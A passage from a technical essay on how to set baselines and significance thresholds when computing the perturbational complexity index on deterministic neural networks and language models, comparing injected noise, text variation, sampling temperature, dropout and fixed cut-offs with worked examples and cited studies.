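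PCI for a deterministic network has the same problem. The measure is undefined or trivial until the experimenter supplies a scale, and changing the scale can change the result. If anything, PCI depends more on the experimenter's choices, because the experimenter must choose n as well as σ.

### Choosing the noise level

The most defensible rule is to set the noise level σ to the largest value that leaves the network's performance intact. A response then counts as significant when it is larger than fluctuations the network can tolerate. Because the network's performance determines σ, an experimenter can't adjust it freely to favour a particular score.

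Goldfeld and colleagues' results illustrate how the rule would work. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits at several noise levels and counted errors on 10,000 test images.

| Noise level σ | Errors (mean and spread over 8 trainings) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 ± 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 2200 ± 520 |

The activations lie between −1 and 1, so noise with σ = 0.1 is 5% of the range. It did no measurable harm. At σ = 0.2 the errors rose well beyond the variation between trainings, but accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. An experimenter who allowed a loss of one percentage point would accept this noise level. The rule therefore allows values of σ, and thresholds, that differ by a factor of two unless the experimenter fixes the permitted loss beforehand. These networks were trained with the noise and could adapt to it, so a network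 trained without noise would probably tolerate less.

The permitted noise also depends on the task. Telling digits apart is easy, and a network with the same layers but a harder task might fail at half the noise. A robust network therefore gets a higher threshold than a fragile one, even if the pulse moves their activations equally. This is defensible, since small changes don't matter in a robust network, but it means a difference in PCI between two networks may reflect robustness rather than the pattern of the response.

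Performance is also a coarse check, because a network can keep giving the right answers while its internal activity changes. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore compared the activations of noisy and noise-free networks using cosine similarity (1 for two patterns pointing the same way, about 0 for unrelated ones). Similarity was high at small noise levels and fell as the noise increased, and it was lower in the middle layers. This check matters more than accuracy for PCI, which is computed from the internal activity. An experimenter can average the noisy activations recorded without the pulse and compare them with the deterministic ones. If they differ by more than a typical response to the pulse, as they could with the ReLU unit above, the score does not describe the original network.

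Researchers may also choose a larger σ for convenience. Goldfeld and colleagues recommend tuning the noise for the best performance on new data, but say they sometimes used more because their estimate of mutual information needs fewer samples when the noise is larger. Someone computing PCI would instead be tempted to reduce σ or add a few thousand runs if the pulse evoked too few significant responses, since either change would increase the number.

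None of these rules determines n. The simplest convention is to binarize single runs, which makes σ the only setting but leaves in the random entries described earlier. The alternative is to average over a number of runs fixed in advance, which gives cleaner matrices. In either case, the experimenter can lower σ step by step from the largest permitted value towards the level of rounding error and check whether the networks' ranking by measured complexity changes. If it does, the ranking depends on the noise level.

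## Using variation across inputs as the baseline

A deterministic network's activations still vary from one text to another, and an experimenter can treat that variation as the baseline. This leaves the network unmodified and removes the need to pick a noise level, but the experimenter has to pick the texts instead.

### Many texts, each run once

In the simplest version, the experimenter draws perhaps 1,000 passages from a large text corpus, runs the network once on each without a pulse, and computes each channel's mean and standard deviation at each token position. They then run the network with the pulse on n new passages, average the activations, and apply the brain procedure, with each bootstrap resample averaging n baseline passages. A response counts as significant if it is larger than the choice of texts alone would plausibly produce.

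The bootstrap's assumptions can hold reasonably well here. Passages from 1,000 unrelated documents are independent draws, but 1,000 passages cut from 20 books share subjects and styles, so they behave more like 20 draws. The pulsed passages also have to come from the same corpus as the baseline. If the experimenter pulses the network on only one text, activity on the other texts is a poor estimate of what that text would have produced without the pulse.

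The best argument for this baseline is that it uses variation that occurs in the network's ordinary use. A response of three standard deviations moves a channel further than almost any text in the corpus does. Training adjusted the later layers to activations in the ordinary range and did little to prepare them for responses outside it. The procedure also measures each channel's response relative to that channel's own variation, so the arbitrary scale of a unit's weights doesn't affect the result.

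### A consistent response that never counts

Suppose a channel's activation varies across texts with a standard deviation of 5, and the pulse raises it by exactly 1 on every text. A threshold of three standard deviations is 15, so a response of 1 never passes. Yet a paired comparison of two runs on a single text, with and without the pulse, is enough to detect it.

Binarizing the raw activations doesn't help. If the channel's values are normally distributed, they fall more than 15 from the mean on 0.27% of texts without the pulse and on 0.32% with it, so about five in six of the resulting 1s would appear even without the pulse.

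Averaging over texts recovers the response. The spread of the average is 5/√n, so the threshold falls to 1 at 225 texts, where the response exceeds it about half the time. With 625 texts, the response exceeds the threshold about 98% of the time. But the threshold now depends on the number of texts, just as it depended on the number of runs when noise was added.

Researchers who perturb language models often compare runs text by text instead. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) perturbed activations on 30 short prompts, measured how far downstream activations moved from their unperturbed values on each prompt, and took the median. It studied activation plateaus, the tendency of a network to absorb small perturbations to ordinary activations. A baseline that set the threshold at 15 would hide this effect, because a fully absorbed perturbation and one that shifted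 the channel by 1 would both be recorded as 0.

Treating differences between texts as noise also discards information the experimenter has, since the text fully determines the activation. The channels that respond most to content vary most across texts, so they get the highest thresholds. For example, a pulse might shift two channels by 1, where the first varies so much across texts that its threshold is above 1, and the second has a standard deviation of only 0.1 because hardly any text affects it. Only the second is marked 1 in the binary response matrix. The matrix then mostly describes channels that text rarely affects.

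The 0 is correct if the experimenter wants to know whether the pulse pushed the channel outside its ordinary range, but wrong if they want to know what the pulse caused. They can also combine the two approaches by measuring the paired difference, d, in units of the standard deviation across texts, s, and marking a 1 where |d| > k s. The example channel gets a 0 at k = 3 and a 1 at k = 0.1. This threshold does not test statistical significance, and the experimenter chooses k.

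### The tokens before the pulse

The version closest to the brain procedure uses a single running text. The experimenter applies the pulse at, say, token 201 and takes the activations at tokens 1 to 200 as the baseline. The bootstrap resamples token steps, and a response counts as significant if it is larger than the channel's earlier fluctuations.

The bootstrap is poorly suited to token steps. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran two language models on samples from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The correlation between activations a fixed distance apart changed with position in the text, so the activity was not stationary. The number of independent directions in which activations varied from text to text also rose steadily with position. An artificial stationary signal built for comparison showed neither trend. A baseline taken from the start of a text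 therefore doesn't describe the network's condition when it receives a pulse later in the text.

The steps are not interchangeable either. Lubana and colleagues found that up to 80% of the variance of a token's activations lay in directions that the preceding 500 tokens already spanned. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how the similarity between two tokens' activations fades as the distance between the tokens grows. It faded more slowly in deeper layers, both in a small transformer trained on artificial data and in Gemma 2 9B, a pretrained language model. They attribute this to abstract features, such as the topic, that stay active over long stretches. Removing the most persistent features reduced the similarity.

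Correlation between tokens makes the baseline mean less precise. If a channel's values at neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 200 tokens estimate the channel's mean about as well as 10 independent ones. The error in the baseline mean is then about 0.3 standard deviations instead of 0.07. Drawing tokens one at a time also breaks up stretches where activity changes slowly, so the imitation responses fluctuate more from step to step than the network's real responses. Drawing whole blocks of tokens would preserve these stretches, but if they last for dozens of tokens, a history of 200 contains only a few.

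The failure is more obvious when the content changes. If the text switches from prose to computer code at token 201, many channels will move far from their earlier range, and the matrix may fill with ones even without a pulse. An experimenter recording from a brain couldn't easily rule this out for a single trial. In a deterministic network, a run without the pulse shows whether this has happened, and it also makes the token history unnecessary as a baseline.

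### Repeated generations at a set temperature

When a language model writes text, a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If two tokens have scores 2 apart, the higher-scoring one is chosen 88% of the time at temperature 1, 95% at 0.7 and 69% at 2.5.

An experimenter can sample several hundred continuations of the same prompt without a pulse and use the spread of activations at each step as the baseline. The bootstrap then resamples these continuations. A response is significant if it is larger than the differences in activations expected between continuations of that prompt.

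For any one step, this satisfies the bootstrap's assumptions well, because runs with different random draws are independent and identically distributed. But the spread changes greatly from step to step. Before the first token is drawn, every run has processed the same prompt, so the activations are identical and the standard deviation is 0. It grows as the continuations diverge. A pulse on the last token of the prompt therefore leads to division by zero again, while the response to the same pulse 100 tokens later may have to exceed a high threshold.

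The randomness is also outside the network. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that resetting the random-number generator to the same seed reproduces the same tokens. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so there is no baseline. The temperature plays much the same role as the noise level σ, although a model's usual temperature is a less arbitrary starting point.

Sampling and changing the text measure different kinds of variation. For a channel's activation a, the total variance across prompts and runs is

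Var(a) = Var(mean of a for each prompt) + average of Var(a within each prompt)

Repeated generations from one prompt measure only that prompt's share of the second term. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies this kind of decomposition to test scores and notes that the run-to-run part disappears at temperature 0.

Either variation across prompts or variation across repeated samples can be larger. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36.43% of the variance in the originality of models' answers, while repeated sampling explained 10.56%. For fluency, the quantity of output, prompts explained 4.22% and sampling 33.70%. In standard deviations, prompts varied originality 1.9 times as much as sampling did, but varied fluency only about a third as much. The study measured outputs rather than activations, but if channels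 differ in the same way, switching baselines would raise the threshold for some channels and lower it for others.

Giving the model a fixed text would keep the words the same in the pulsed and unpulsed runs, but it would also remove the sampling variation intended as the baseline.

### Units with extreme activations

Many language models have a few units whose activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations were massive. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, while an activation of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

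No single threshold in raw units suits both. The next table compares a shared threshold, set at three standard deviations of the extreme activation, with separate thresholds for each.

| | Median activation | Extreme activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across texts | 0.3 | 141 |
| Shared threshold | 423 (1,410 standard deviations) | 423 (3 standard deviations) |
| Separate threshold | 0.9 | 423 |
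| Separate threshold as a share of the mean | 450% | 17% |

With the shared threshold, ordinary units would almost never get a 1, so the matrix would describe only a handful of units. Lowering the shared threshold to 0.9 would give the extreme unit a 1 for a change of 0.04%.

Separate thresholds fix this, but they test how unusual a response is for its unit rather than how large it is. An unusual response can still be small, and the next layer receives the activations themselves, not their standard scores. In the extreme units, the network depends on the size of the activations but not on how they vary between texts. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, but when they set each one to its average, accuracy was 68.94%.

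Newer models have such units too. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found them in six models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with activations reaching about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They traced these activations to one channel in the input of an early layer, which averages about 8.8 on tokens with massive activations. The layer's output jumped when they moved the largest value of a random input into that channel, but not when they moved it into either of two other channels. A pulse that raised that channel could therefore produce a huge response in a few units that an equally strong pulse in another direction would not.

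The baseline also depends on which text positions it includes. In GPT-2, the massive activations occur only on the starting token. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) identifies the units as 447, 378 and 138 and reports that such activations reach around 3,000. If a baseline of 100 tokens includes the starting token, a unit that otherwise varies by about 1 gets a standard deviation of about 300 and a threshold of about 900. Scaling by channel doesn't protect the other channels if the threshold is the largest scaled value in the baseline, because the spike has a scaled value of about 10, twice the threshold of 4.9 for 10,000 independent normal entries.

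Dropping the starting token solves the problem for GPT-2 but not for every model. In some models, massive activations also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" or "of". *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, possibly because of the choice of tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) did find massive activations in Llama-3-8B. Other units are extreme on most inputs, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found them most common in the last layer. On average across the models in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), a single unit accounted for about 9% of the total variance and the top five for about 19%.

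Massive activations also vary little once they appear. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's activations in Qwen3-4B pointed in nearly the same direction across different inputs and later layers. Many recorded layers would then repeat one pattern, which would lower the complexity score. A unit that is off for every text in the corpus has a standard deviation of 0, so scaling it fails as before.

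A percentile is less sensitive to extreme values than a standard deviation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes the usual practice for testing what a unit represents: mark the top fraction of its activations over a dataset, for example the top 5%, as 1. The fraction is a free parameter that researchers typically tune on a small set of units. They can tune it because an explanation of a unit can be checked against data, whereas a complexity score has no known correct value to tune towards.

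### How the choice of corpus changes the score

The main weakness of this baseline is that the score for the same network and pulse can change with the corpus. Suppose a channel averages 0 on prose and 10 on computer code, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. Prose alone or code alone gives a threshold of 3. A half-and-half corpus gives a standard deviation of √(1 + 25), or 5.1, and a threshold of about 15. A response of 4 therefore passes the threshold from either pure corpus but fails the one from the mixture.

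*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that one unit in the language model BERT appeared to encode different concepts depending on which text dataset researchers used to examine it.

Quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, raises a similar problem. Engineers estimate the range of each activation from sample texts called calibration data. *Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026) compares two rules for setting the range. Using the largest value covers everything in the sample, but one extreme activation leaves little precision for typical ones. Using a percentile keeps more precision for typical activations but cuts off the extremes.

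The evidence on how much the calibration data matters is mixed. *TWLA* (2026) tried three corpora and got consistently worse results with one of them, possibly because its text was less representative. The number of samples and which ones were randomly chosen made almost no difference. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that for models trained to reason step by step, the type of text strongly affected one method, GPTQ, but not the others it tested. The unaffected methods used the data only to set ranges or find extreme channels, which is close to what a baseline for PCI requires. A channel's range may therefore be stable enough across corpora for quantization. However, stable accuracy after compression doesn't guarantee a stable pattern of ones in a binarized matrix, and none of these studies measured complexity.

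When networks are compared, the same corpus can give them different thresholds even if the pulse affects them equally. For example, a model trained mainly on code may vary more on code than a general model does. An experimenter can repeat the analysis on a second, very different corpus to check whether the networks rank in the same order.

### When the baseline is the other conditions

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026), a study of GPT-2-medium, shows how much a score can depend on the comparison set. Its index borrows from neuroscience, as PCI does, and depends on variation between runs. Unlike PCI, it uses no pulse and no binary matrix.

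The researchers had the model write 256 tokens in each of 75 trials, 15 for each of five conditions. In the first three conditions, it answered reasoning prompts, had to repeat a word or phrase, or answered the reasoning prompts at temperature 2.5. In the other two, it answered the reasoning prompts after the researchers had either removed 12 of the 16 attention heads in each of the last four layers or added random noise to those layers' weights. They recorded 128 channels from four earlier layers and scaled each channel by its own mean and standard deviation over the 256 tokens.

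They then computed two quantities per trial. Integration measures how long fluctuations persist, adjusted so that it peaks at a value typical of waking brains. Metastability measures how much the channels' synchrony varies over time. They z-scored each quantity across all 75 trials and averaged the two z-scores to get the index.

The last column of the table shows the index recalculated with the repetition and high-temperature trials left out of the mean, but with the original standard deviations.

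| Condition | Integration | Metastability | Index (± standard error) | Index relative to three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 | 0.15 |
| Repetition | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 | – |
| High temperature | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 | – |
| Heads removed | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 | −0.09 |
| Noise in weights | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 | −0.07 |

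The five index values sum to exactly 0, as they must when every condition has the same number of trials and the scale's zero is their common mean. The damaged networks score above zero only because the repetition and high-temperature conditions lower the mean. Without those two conditions, the same networks score below zero. Ugail and Howard describe the index as relative, not absolute.

Standardizing also enlarges small differences. Metastability ranges only from 0.039 to 0.041, but that gap can look large if trials vary very little. Trials vary because their prompts differ and because of sampling. The researchers drew 15 prompts per condition at random from a set of 10, so each condition had about eight different prompts on average. They acknowledge that the trials are not fully independent because some prompts repeat.

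The paper's statistics also warrant caution because they are inconsistent. The standard errors in the table imply a t value of about 7.9 for reasoning against repetition, but the paper reports 2.48, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For all five conditions together, the table implies an F value of about 23, but the paper reports 3.75. By the paper's tests, reasoning differed significantly only from high-temperature sampling.

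One of the robustness checks also illustrates how the text a model generates can affect its recordings. On recordings from blocks 1 and 4 alone, the network with heads removed scored 0.444 and the intact one 0.196, reversing their order. Those blocks come long before the damaged ones, so the damage cannot affect them within a single forward pass. As Ugail and Howard suggest, the damaged network probably wrote different tokens, which the early layers then processed as input.

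## Using dropout as the source of variation

Some networks are trained with dropout, a source of randomness meant to reduce overfitting, which occurs when a network memorizes its training examples and does poorly on new ones. On every training pass, the software sets each unit's activation to 0 with probability p, the dropout rate, and multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.1, about a tenth of the activations become 0 and the rest grow by 11%. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. An experimenter who leaves it on gets runs that differ on the same input, and can use their spread as the baseline for PCI.

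With the other layers held fixed, dropout's rescaling keeps each layer's expected value equal to its value without noise. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as injecting noise in an unbiased way. Averages can still shift after a ReLU, as they can with added noise.

### The spread of one unit's input

Suppose a unit adds up contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, each the product of an input unit's activation and a weight. Dropout multiplies every contribution by its own random factor, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The factor has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1/(1 − p), so its variance is 1/(1 − p) − 1, or p/(1 − p). The factors are independent, so the variances add:

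Var(sum) = p/(1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …)

Suppose two units have inputs that each sum to 10, with p = 0.1. A diffuse unit receives 100 contributions of 0.1, so the squares sum to 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. A concentrated unit receives one contribution of 10, so the square is 100 and the standard deviation is about 3.3. If a pulse raises both sums by 2, the diffuse unit responds at 6 baseline standard deviations and the concentrated unit at 0.6. With a single run and a threshold of 4.9, the diffuse unit gets a 1 and the concentrated unit a 0. The size of the response needed to get a 1 therefore depends on how many inputs a unit relies on, which is unrelated to the pulse.

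The variation also grows with activity. Doubling every contribution doubles the standard deviation, so a strongly driven unit needs a larger response to pass the threshold. One advantage over adding noise of a fixed size is that the dropout noise reaching later units doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit's weights.

At the other extreme, a unit whose inputs are all silent has no spread across dropout masks, because dropout can only remove existing activity. If the pulse activates such a unit, rescaling its response by the spread means dividing by zero again, so the experimenter needs a special rule for what may be the clearest responses in the network.

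However, an entry whose contributions sum to zero can still vary under dropout. Contributions of +5 and −5 cancel but give a standard deviation of 2.4 at p = 0.1. If the pulse enlarges them to +20 and −20, the sum is still 0 but the standard deviation is 9.4. The threshold comes from the runs without the pulse, which vary less, so about one in five such entries would pass a threshold of 4.9 even though the average input has not changed. Averaging over more runs doesn't help, because it shrinks both standard deviations by the same factor.

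### The dropout rate as a dial

For fixed activations, the standard deviation is proportional to √(p/(1 − p)), so p sets the threshold much as the level of added noise does. The number of runs matters in the same way as it does with added noise. The last column of the table gives the drop when the concentrated unit loses its only input, measured in that unit's standard deviations.

| Dropout rate p | Spread, diffuse unit | Spread, concentrated unit | Largest drop, concentrated unit |
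|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 31.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 |

At low dropout rates, changing p no longer reliably changes the response a unit needs to cross the threshold. With p = 0.001, the concentrated unit loses its input in only one run out of a thousand, but its response then falls by 31.6 standard deviations. If the experimenter binarizes single runs, one such drop becomes the baseline maximum and raises the threshold to about 31.6 standard deviations for every unit. The diffuse unit then needs a response of about 1.0, the same as at p = 0.01. Averaging smooths out the drops only if the number of runs is many times 1/p, here many thousands.

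The formula covers dropout in a single layer. With dropout in several layers, earlier masks (the random patterns of silenced units) also change the contributions, so an experimenter would have to measure the combined spread by running the network.

### The spread as model uncertainty

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives a reason to treat the spread of outputs across dropout masks as a measure of the model's uncertainty. In Bayesian statistics, many sets of weights are plausible given the training data, and a model is uncertain where their predictions disagree. The paper shows that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a type of probabilistic model, so each random mask stands for one plausible network. In Monte Carlo dropout, the user runs the network many times with dropout on, takes the average output as the prediction,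 and takes the variance plus a constant for noise in the data as the uncertainty.

In one of their tests, networks trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii predicted a point far outside the data. The ordinary network gave a senseless value with confidence. With dropout left on, the prediction was still senseless, but its wide spread indicated that it was unreliable.

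The derivation that interprets variation under dropout as uncertainty left by the training data applies to networks trained with dropout. Its practical tests concern outputs, which can be checked against correct values, whereas PCI uses internal activations, which can't. If the interpretation held generally, a dropout baseline would give "significant" a meaning that an arbitrary noise level lacks, because a response would count when it exceeded the uncertainty about the network's activations.

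The Bayesian reading of dropout has also drawn criticism. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, argue that dropout changes the Bayesian model it is meant to approximate. On problems with an exact solution, its predictions gave zero probability to the true model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites an earlier claim by Osband that the method cannot capture every type of uncertainty, and several papers in which other methods did better.

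Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained small networks on points from a curve, leaving a gap in the middle of the range, and compared the dropout spread with the uncertainty from two established Bayesian methods. Both Bayesian methods grew less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as they should, but the dropout spread stayed nearly constant across the whole range. Pooling networks with different random starting weights gave a more sensible profile, so much of the missing uncertainty lay in the differences between separately trained networks. These were toy problems and the networks had two hidden layers, and the researchers say that rejecting the method fully would take more experiments.

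Monte Carlo dropout remains in use, largely because it takes little computation. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review of methods in engineering, says it makes uncertainty estimates computationally practical in large networks, but acknowledges its limitations. *Rate-In* (2024) treats dropout as controlled noise injection and adjusts the rate for each layer and each input, because one fixed rate can give poor estimates. An experimenter could still compute PCI with a constant spread, but it would weaken the claim that the size of the spread depends on what the network has learned. Without that claim, the dropout rate p is just a setting the experimenter chooses.

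### Networks that train with dropout

The best remaining argument for a particular p is that the network was trained with it, and so learned to work despite dropout at that rate. According to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025), the older language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 0.1, whereas no dropout is reported for the LLaMA models.

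Developers of large models stopped using dropout because these models typically see their training text only once and have little chance to memorize it. Liu and colleagues trained a BERT model and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on a single pass through the data at different dropout rates. The models without dropout did best on every measure, including next-word prediction accuracy and tests of grammar. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than using none.

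Dropout is still used when a model sees the same text repeatedly during training. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) used a dropout rate of 0.1 for 130-million-parameter models that went through their data ten times, and removed it for 350-million-parameter models with much more data. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models resembling Llama 3 with several forms of dropout, and continued training larger models with dropout at p = 0.3. An experimenter therefore has to check each model's training recipe, because its age and architecture don't show whether it was trained with dropout.

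The recipe also has to specify where dropout is applied. The 130-million-parameter models used attention dropout, which usually drops links between tokens rather than individual units. Dropping one link removes everything that one attention head would have taken from a token, so many units change together. The first token can attend only to itself, so each head's input to it depends on a single link. Dropping individual units at the same rate would produce quite different noise, which the network was not trained with.

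Even native dropout can reduce accuracy at test time. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 small transformers, many of them from the BERT and GPT-2 families, to label statements true or false. They ran each model 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.1. Ten of the 19 were more accurate with dropout off. The worst affected, a version of RoBERTa specialized in answering questions, fell from 73.5% accuracy without dropout to 49.7% with it, which is no better than guessing.

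In Caiado and Hahsler's experiments, one model's accuracy varied between runs even with dropout supposedly off, which suggests that some randomness remained. Another model showed no variation with dropout on, so the dropout noise either changed none of its answers or never took effect. Average accuracy on the reasoning questions was about 50% from the start and had no room to fall, which weakens their conclusion that dropout damages memory much more than reasoning. For PCI, the first two results are a reason to confirm that activations change with dropout on and repeat exactly with it off.

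### Switching dropout on in a network that never had it

Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, applied dropout at test time to networks trained without it. They expected only a narrow range of dropout rates to be useful, because high rates would spoil the predictions and very low rates would produce too little spread. This held for a network that counts people in surveillance images. Its error rose exponentially as the rate increased from 0.001 to 0.5, so they used rates between 0.001 and 0.01. In much smaller networks with a single hidden layer, adding dropout after training did better on average than training with it, probably because training with dropout left these networks too little capacity.

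They corrected for the small spread by multiplying the variance by the average ratio of the squared prediction error to the dropout variance. This works for predictions because the errors can be measured against the true answers in a validation set. PCI has no equivalent, because nobody knows the "error" of a hidden unit. An experimenter who rescaled the spread would again be choosing the threshold.

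At first sight, large language models seem much more tolerant. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. According to their technical manuals, these models were trained without dropout or added noise. The researchers applied dropout in every layer to the tokens of one of two sentences. In one test, the models had to identify the disturbed sentence, and in another they had to answer an easy question about the sentences' content. The table gives results for four of the models. Its last column is the ratio between the spreads at the two rates, calculated from the formula above.

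| Model | Highest rate before the model could tell which sentence was disturbed | Highest rate with at least 95% of easy questions right | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.012 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.46 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.36 | 0.86 | 3.3 |

A dropout rate of 0.1 was too high for the crowd-counting network, but Llama tolerated 0.46. Much of this gap comes from the tasks, since choosing between two sentences, only one of which carries noise, is far easier than estimating a number from an image while dropout affects nearly the whole network. A PCI baseline would need dropout on every token, so the figures in the table are probably too high for that purpose.

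They also don't determine a single dropout rate. Any rate between the two columns disturbs the model noticeably without ruining its answers, and the threshold changes by a factor of 2 to 9 across that range. An experimenter could adopt the lower value as a convention because weaker noise had no visible effect on that test. But Seed-OSS-36B would still have almost seven times the spread of Qwen3.8-27B for the same contributions.

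### What dropout noise stands for

Added noise represents interference of a fixed size, like a slightly unreliable signal in every unit, while dropout represents missing units. A response that passes a dropout threshold is larger than the change from losing a random tenth of the network's units, which is a sensible standard for studying redundancy. Neither method resembles a brain's background activity very closely. Dropout also cannot make a silent unit fluctuate, whereas living neurons can fire spontaneously.

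Networks can distinguish the two kinds of noise internally, even at comparable strengths. When Fornasiere and colleagues gave the models a few labelled examples of each, most improved at naming the kind applied to a new sentence, and three averaged above 75% accuracy. The two baselines may therefore mark different units, even when matched in overall size.

Multiplicative Gaussian noise is a variant of dropout that multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1. If the variance is p/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate, it produces the same spread as dropout without the sudden large drops. Gal and Ghahramani state that their results extend to it. As with dropout, units with zero activation stay at zero.

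Sharing random numbers between the pulsed and unpulsed runs fully cancels small added noise but only partly cancels dropout noise. The shared mask removes some of the contributions that the pulse changed, so the paired difference still varies from mask to mask. This variation shows how much the pulse's effect depends on a few units, which may be more useful to know than whether the effect passes a threshold.

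No published study appears to have used or formally proposed dropout as the baseline for PCI. *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity* comes close to the idea of perturbing a trained network in a thought experiment where someone alters the picture of a hand shown to a perfect hand detector, but it does not use dropout to set a threshold. GPT-2 would be a reasonable first case because the dropout rate used in its training, 0.1, is documented. Repeating the measurement at 0.05 and 0.2, between which the spread would differ by a factor of about 2.2, would show whether the score depends on using the training rate.

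## Setting the threshold without any source of noise

Injected noise, varied texts and dropout all give the baseline a spread, and the experimenter largely decides how wide it is. An experimenter can instead set the threshold by a rule that needs no spread, such as marking every response above the median. The simplest rules use only the recorded response, so they run on a deterministic network without dividing by zero, unless a channel doesn't vary at all.

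### Cut-offs taken from the response itself

Sanz Perl, Escrichs and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-dependent perturbation of whole-brain model working in different regimes reveals the role*, applied a fixed cut-off to signals from a computer model of 68 brain regions. Each region is a noisy oscillator, and one parameter determines whether it oscillates on its own or only fluctuates around a resting point. The researchers drove a matching pair of regions, one in each hemisphere, with a periodic force for 600 time steps, switched the force off and analysed the next 200 steps. They z-scored the signals (subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation) and marked a 1 wherever a value exceeded 2. They then computed the normalized Lempel-Ziv score, averaged it over 100 simulations and subtracted the score of the same model without the force.

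In the oscillating version of the model, the scores with and without the force were almost equal for every pair of regions and every strength. In the fluctuating version they differed for many regions, but the regions with the strongest responses had the lowest values. A strong force apparently made the activity more orderly. Subtracting the background score therefore measures how much the pulse changes the complexity of all the activity, not the complexity of the part that the pulse caused. In a deterministic network, this subtraction works only on raw activations, because the paired difference of a run without a pulse is 0 everywhere and has no score to subtract.

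If the mean and standard deviation come from the response itself, whether the z-score exceeds the cut-off of 2 depends on how brief the response is. In that case the cut-off is not a significance level, although it resembles one because a normally distributed signal exceeds it about 2.3% of the time. Suppose a channel responds at a constant amplitude for a share q of the time steps and is silent for the rest. Its z-score while active is √((1 − q)/q), which exceeds 2 only if q is below one fifth. A sine wave's z-score peaks at 1.41, so it is never binarized to 1.

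This may partly explain why the score hardly changed in the oscillating model. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers also measured how much the force changed the synchrony between regions while it was on. That measure has no cut-off, and it barely changed in the oscillating model either.

A median cut-off marks exactly half of the entries as 1, unless many entries are tied. Other quantiles fix the active fraction at other values. The source entropy is then the same for every network, and no matrix is too sparse to score. However, the active fraction no longer shows how far the response spread.

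Suppose 5 of 100 channels respond to a pulse with a steady amplitude of 10, and the other 95 respond with amplitudes of about 0.001 that vary at random. With a threshold of 1, the matrix has five rows of ones, and PCI for a long recording is close to 0, as it should be for a local response. With a median cut-off over the whole matrix, nearly half of the tiny responses also become ones, and PCI is about 0.95. PCI is meant to be high only for responses that are both widespread and varied, but the median cut-off gives a high score to variation that may be too small to matter.

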